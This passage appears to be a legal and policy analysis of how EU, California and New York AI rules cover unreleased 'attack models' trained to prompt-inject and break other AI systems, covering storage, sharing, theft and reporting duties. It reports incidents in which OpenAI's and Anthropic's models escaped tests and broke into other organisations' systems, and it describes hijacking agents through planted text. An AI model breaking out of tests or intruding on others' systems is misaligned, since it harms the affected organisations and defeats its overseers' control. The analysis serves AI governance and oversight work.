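Lawyers dispute whether the European Union's AI Act applies to a model that is never released, but if it does, it matters more than any other law here. A voluntary code of practice sets out how makers of general-purpose models can meet the Act's requirements. The main American rules are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

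| Step | What applies | Whom the company must tell | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | New York requires a disclosure statement about the company. The AI Act probably doesn't apply yet. | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | $1,000 a day for failing to file |
| Storage | Both states require a published framework that covers the security of unreleased weights. The EU code adds measures against insiders. | The public, with sensitive details removed | State fines; EU fines if the Act applies |
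| Internal use | Both states require the company to assess and manage catastrophic risks. The AI Act may apply if the model is essential to a product. | Both states, normally every three months | State fines; EU fines if the Act applies |
| Sharing with a partner | Both states require a transparency report if the partner uses the model for its own tests. The AI Act probably applies if the partner is in the EU. | The public; also the EU's AI Office, if the company signed the code | State fines; EU fines if the Act applies |
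| Theft of the weights | The states require a report only if someone dies or is injured. The EU code covers serious cybersecurity breaches. | California within 15 days, New York within 72 hours, the AI Office within five days | State fines; EU fines if the Act applies |
| Theft of the attack archive alone | Probably nothing specific | Probably nobody | Probably none |

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU's limit is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million.

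### Which attack models the state laws cover

Both states regulate "frontier models", meaning general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. GPT-Red's total therefore includes all the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-5.5, which very probably puts it over the threshold. A company could argue that an attack model is too specialized to be "designed for generality of output", but that argument would be weak for GPT-Red, which can still do ordinary work.

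Small attack models fall far below the threshold. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Qwen3-8B, the model NVIDIA turned into an attacker, has about 8 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴

That is about one-sixtieth of the threshold, and NVIDIA's further training added very little. Yin and colleagues' attacker is half that size and still broke recent frontier models. The threshold measures the resources used to build a model, which poorly predict how well it attacks other models. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definition.

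The EU code has a similar gap. METR (2025) hosts a template safety framework that drops the code's protections for unreleased weights when a model is less capable than at least one open-weight model. If a regulator compares general capability, the protections might not cover a small attack model, even one that attacks better than any public model. They could also stop covering GPT-Red once an open-weight model overtakes GPT-5.5. Comparing attack skill instead would avoid both results.

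### Whether the EU's AI Act reaches internal models

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its maker places it on the market or puts it into service. It also exempts models built and used solely for scientific research.

Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, "placing on the market" includes using a model in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

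OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so GPT-Red was part of how it made a product. OpenAI could reply that GPT-Red is useful but not essential, because the company sold AI models for years without it. That argument gets weaker as agents handle more email and money, because a company may no longer be willing to release an agent without this training. It would be weaker still if OpenAI charged customers to test their systems with GPT-Red, since GPT-Red would then be providing the service itself.

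*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, makes the most detailed case that the Act covers internal models. A general-purpose model on its own falls under the Act only once it is on the market. But when its maker builds it into a larger system and puts that system into service, the Act's preamble treats the model as being on the market too. An attack model with a harness is such a system. Pistillo also points out that if the Act excluded internal general-purpose models, it would oddly cover weaker internal systems but not the strongest ones.

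To interpret the scientific exemption, Pistillo draws on the EU's chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions more leniently than research aimed at a product. Training a deliberately flawed model to study how it fails would probably count as science. Pistillo's examples of product research include reinforcement learning that patches vulnerabilities in existing AI systems, which is close to what GPT-Red is used for. The comparison with chemicals law isn't binding, and Pistillo accepts that scale is a doubtful test because some pure science is done on a very large scale.

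The exemption for testing is harder to apply to an attack model, which is used to test other models. OpenAI could argue that it is testing GPT-5.6 before release and that GPT-Red is only a tool for doing so. A regulator could answer that GPT-Red has been in regular use for months. OpenAI's argument also fails if GPT-Red is still attacking GPT-5.6 after GPT-5.6 goes on sale. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions in any case, so an exercise like the one on OpenAI's vending machine would not qualify.

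The company may have a better defence if it uses the attack model only outside the EU. A system counts as put into service when its maker supplies it for use in the EU. If everyone who runs the model works in America, the Commission would have to rely on a provision covering foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. That provision would cover attacks sent to a colleague in Dublin, but it is much less certain to cover attacks that survive only as changes to GPT-5.6's weights.

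The dispute became urgent when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. According to MLex (2026), the Commission says that internal use "might" count as placing a model on the market and that it will decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this doesn't give companies legal certainty. He thinks lawmakers would need to update the Act if the exemption turned out to cover models that escape a test. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, argues that the Act can't be read as leaving escaped models unregulated.

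The question is harder for an attack model, which can do its work for years without escaping or touching anyone else's computer. Most of the danger comes from someone stealing it, so an interpretation that covers only escapes would leave the model out.

### What the states require for storage and internal use

Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a large developer must review its risk assessments and decide whether its precautions are adequate before using a frontier model extensively inside the company. Its published framework must cover how it protects unreleased weights from outsiders and its own staff. SB 53 requires the company to describe how it "approaches" these matters, while the RAISE Act requires a detailed account of how it "handles" them. Neither law sets a minimum standard, such as two-person approval for copying weights, but a company that does not follow its own framework breaks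 the law.

The EU code requires background checks on employees and contractors who could access unreleased weights, and training in spotting insider threats, according to ASIS International. METR's template also lists encryption and limits on unmonitored access. Such limits would probably do more than background checks to stop an insider like Peter Williams.

Both states also require regular summaries of any assessment the company makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. These go to California's Office of Emergency Services and the New York office in confidence. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of the following:

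- giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evading its developer's or user's control

The definition covers a developer's storage of a model as well as its use. If someone stole a badly protected attack model and used it to get weapons advice from another company's frontier model, the original developer's storage could have contributed to a catastrophe. The definition does not require the stolen model to give the advice itself.

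Prompt injection fits the definition of catastrophic risk less well, even though it is what GPT-Red does best. The definition excludes crimes committed under human oversight, which a criminal directing a stolen attack model arguably provides. The harm may also be spread over many victims. If criminals hijacked 10,000 agents and stole $200,000 through each, a court might treat the $2 billion loss as 10,000 separate incidents, each far too small to count. A company could therefore assess its attack model honestly and tell both states that it found no catastrophic risk.

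New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A few testers in a New York office would probably be enough to bring a model under the law.

### Sharing the model

In both states, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to another party for use, and must then publish a report on its intended uses, restrictions and risks. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model itself is exempt. A government institute could therefore study GPT-Red without triggering a public report. The exemption probably wouldn't cover Google using GPT-Red to attack Gemini, because Google would be evaluating Gemini, not GPT-Red. If OpenAI ran the attacks and returned only the results, Google would never have access to GPT-Red, and OpenAI would probably not have to publish a report.

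In the EU, giving a partner access to a model through an interface can count as placing it on the market, as can offering it for download. A company that has signed the code must send the AI Office a safety and security report before placing a model on the market, as the law firm BCLP explains.

Export rules could also apply if the partner is abroad. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May it said it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software were written for programs, and it's unclear whether they cover a model that writes prompt injections. But the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models in June 2026, so an American developer would be wise to ask before sharing an attack model overseas. A Chinese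 developer would need to check China's draft export controls of October 2026.

### Theft

If someone copied GPT-Red's weights, OpenAI might have no duty under either state's law to tell anyone. Both laws count unauthorised access to weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Stolen money and leaked email don't count unless the loss is large enough to be catastrophic. A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury from a critical safety incident has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

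The whistleblower protections in the same California law use a wider definition, which also covers theft of weights that leads to property damage or loss. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it doesn't require the company to report.

The injury requirement is a particularly bad fit for an attack model. Other developers need a warning while the thief is still trying out attacks, before anyone is hurt. Proving that the theft led to an injury would also be difficult, because the thief's attacks may look like anyone else's. New York could fix this without a new statute. Its office can write rules, potentially including further reporting requirements, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley. A useful rule would require a confidential report of any theft of unreleased weights, whether or not anyone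 has been harmed.

The EU code comes closer to this. According to BCLP, it requires a serious cybersecurity breach to be reported within five days, and the theft of an attack model would very likely qualify. The deadline drops to two days if the model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. But these deadlines apply only if the Act covers the attack model.

### Attack skill in company frameworks

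State regulators can hold a company to its own framework, so it matters whether that framework treats skill at breaking other AI models as a danger. The 2025 frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no threshold for this skill.

| Company | Main risks with thresholds in 2025 | Closest match to an attack model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cybersecurity |
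| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | None; it was monitoring cyber skills without a formal threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Cybersecurity |

OpenAI's "High" cybersecurity threshold covered models that automate finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice. An email agent that obeys planted text arguably has such a vulnerability. But developers mostly measure cyber skill on ordinary software and networks. GPT-Red might do no better than GPT-5.5 on those tests, which would not measure what OpenAI's extra training added.

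Some other categories sound relevant but cover different problems. OpenAI listed "undermining safeguards" as an area for research, but the term referred to a model working against the safeguards placed on itself. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold concerned influence over people. Automated AI research covers speeding up AI development, and an attack model helps with only a small part of that.

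These frameworks used attacks on AI models to check whether a product's safeguards were good enough, so in them a strong attack model is a tool for measuring safeguards. That made sense when the attacker was a person or a prompted chatbot, but it makes less sense for a trained attack model that its owner considers too dangerous to release.

A company could add a threshold based on what an attack model can do that public tools can't. For example, it might require its strictest security once the model breaks twice as many hardened test scenarios as the best openly available attacker. The company could then relax that security if public tools improved enough to put the model back below the threshold.

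A company framework can still apply to an internal model after something goes wrong. The prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for release, but OpenAI said it would take its findings to its safety committees under its Preparedness Framework. An attack model that works as intended might never prompt such a review.

### What regulators are doing

The EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request fines since 2 August 2026. The unit with these powers had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, and Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which may be the most likely way for it to learn of an attack model that a company has never announced.

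By September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about their summer incidents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The requests cover outside evaluation and monitoring, as well as security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The answers could reveal an internal attack model even if the Act turns out not to cover it.

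Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 6 December the Commission was still saying publicly that it had only asked for information and was assessing the replies. The sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission took that position and the courts agreed, companies would find it much harder to treat an in-house attack model as exempt.

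Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex that fines are the AI Office's strongest power. The Act also lets the Commission ask a company to withdraw a model from the market, but that would have no effect on a model that was never put on the market.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which has made demands of Anthropic and OpenAI, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It could therefore pursue a company that publicly promised to keep an attack model isolated and didn't, even where no AI law applied. A company that made no such promise would be harder to pursue on those grounds.

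Proposals in Congress include placing government evaluators inside AI companies. That would change the table's entry for internal use, because the evaluators would see the attack model itself instead of the company's summary. They could also check whether the company had assessed the model at all, which neither state can easily tell from the summaries it receives.
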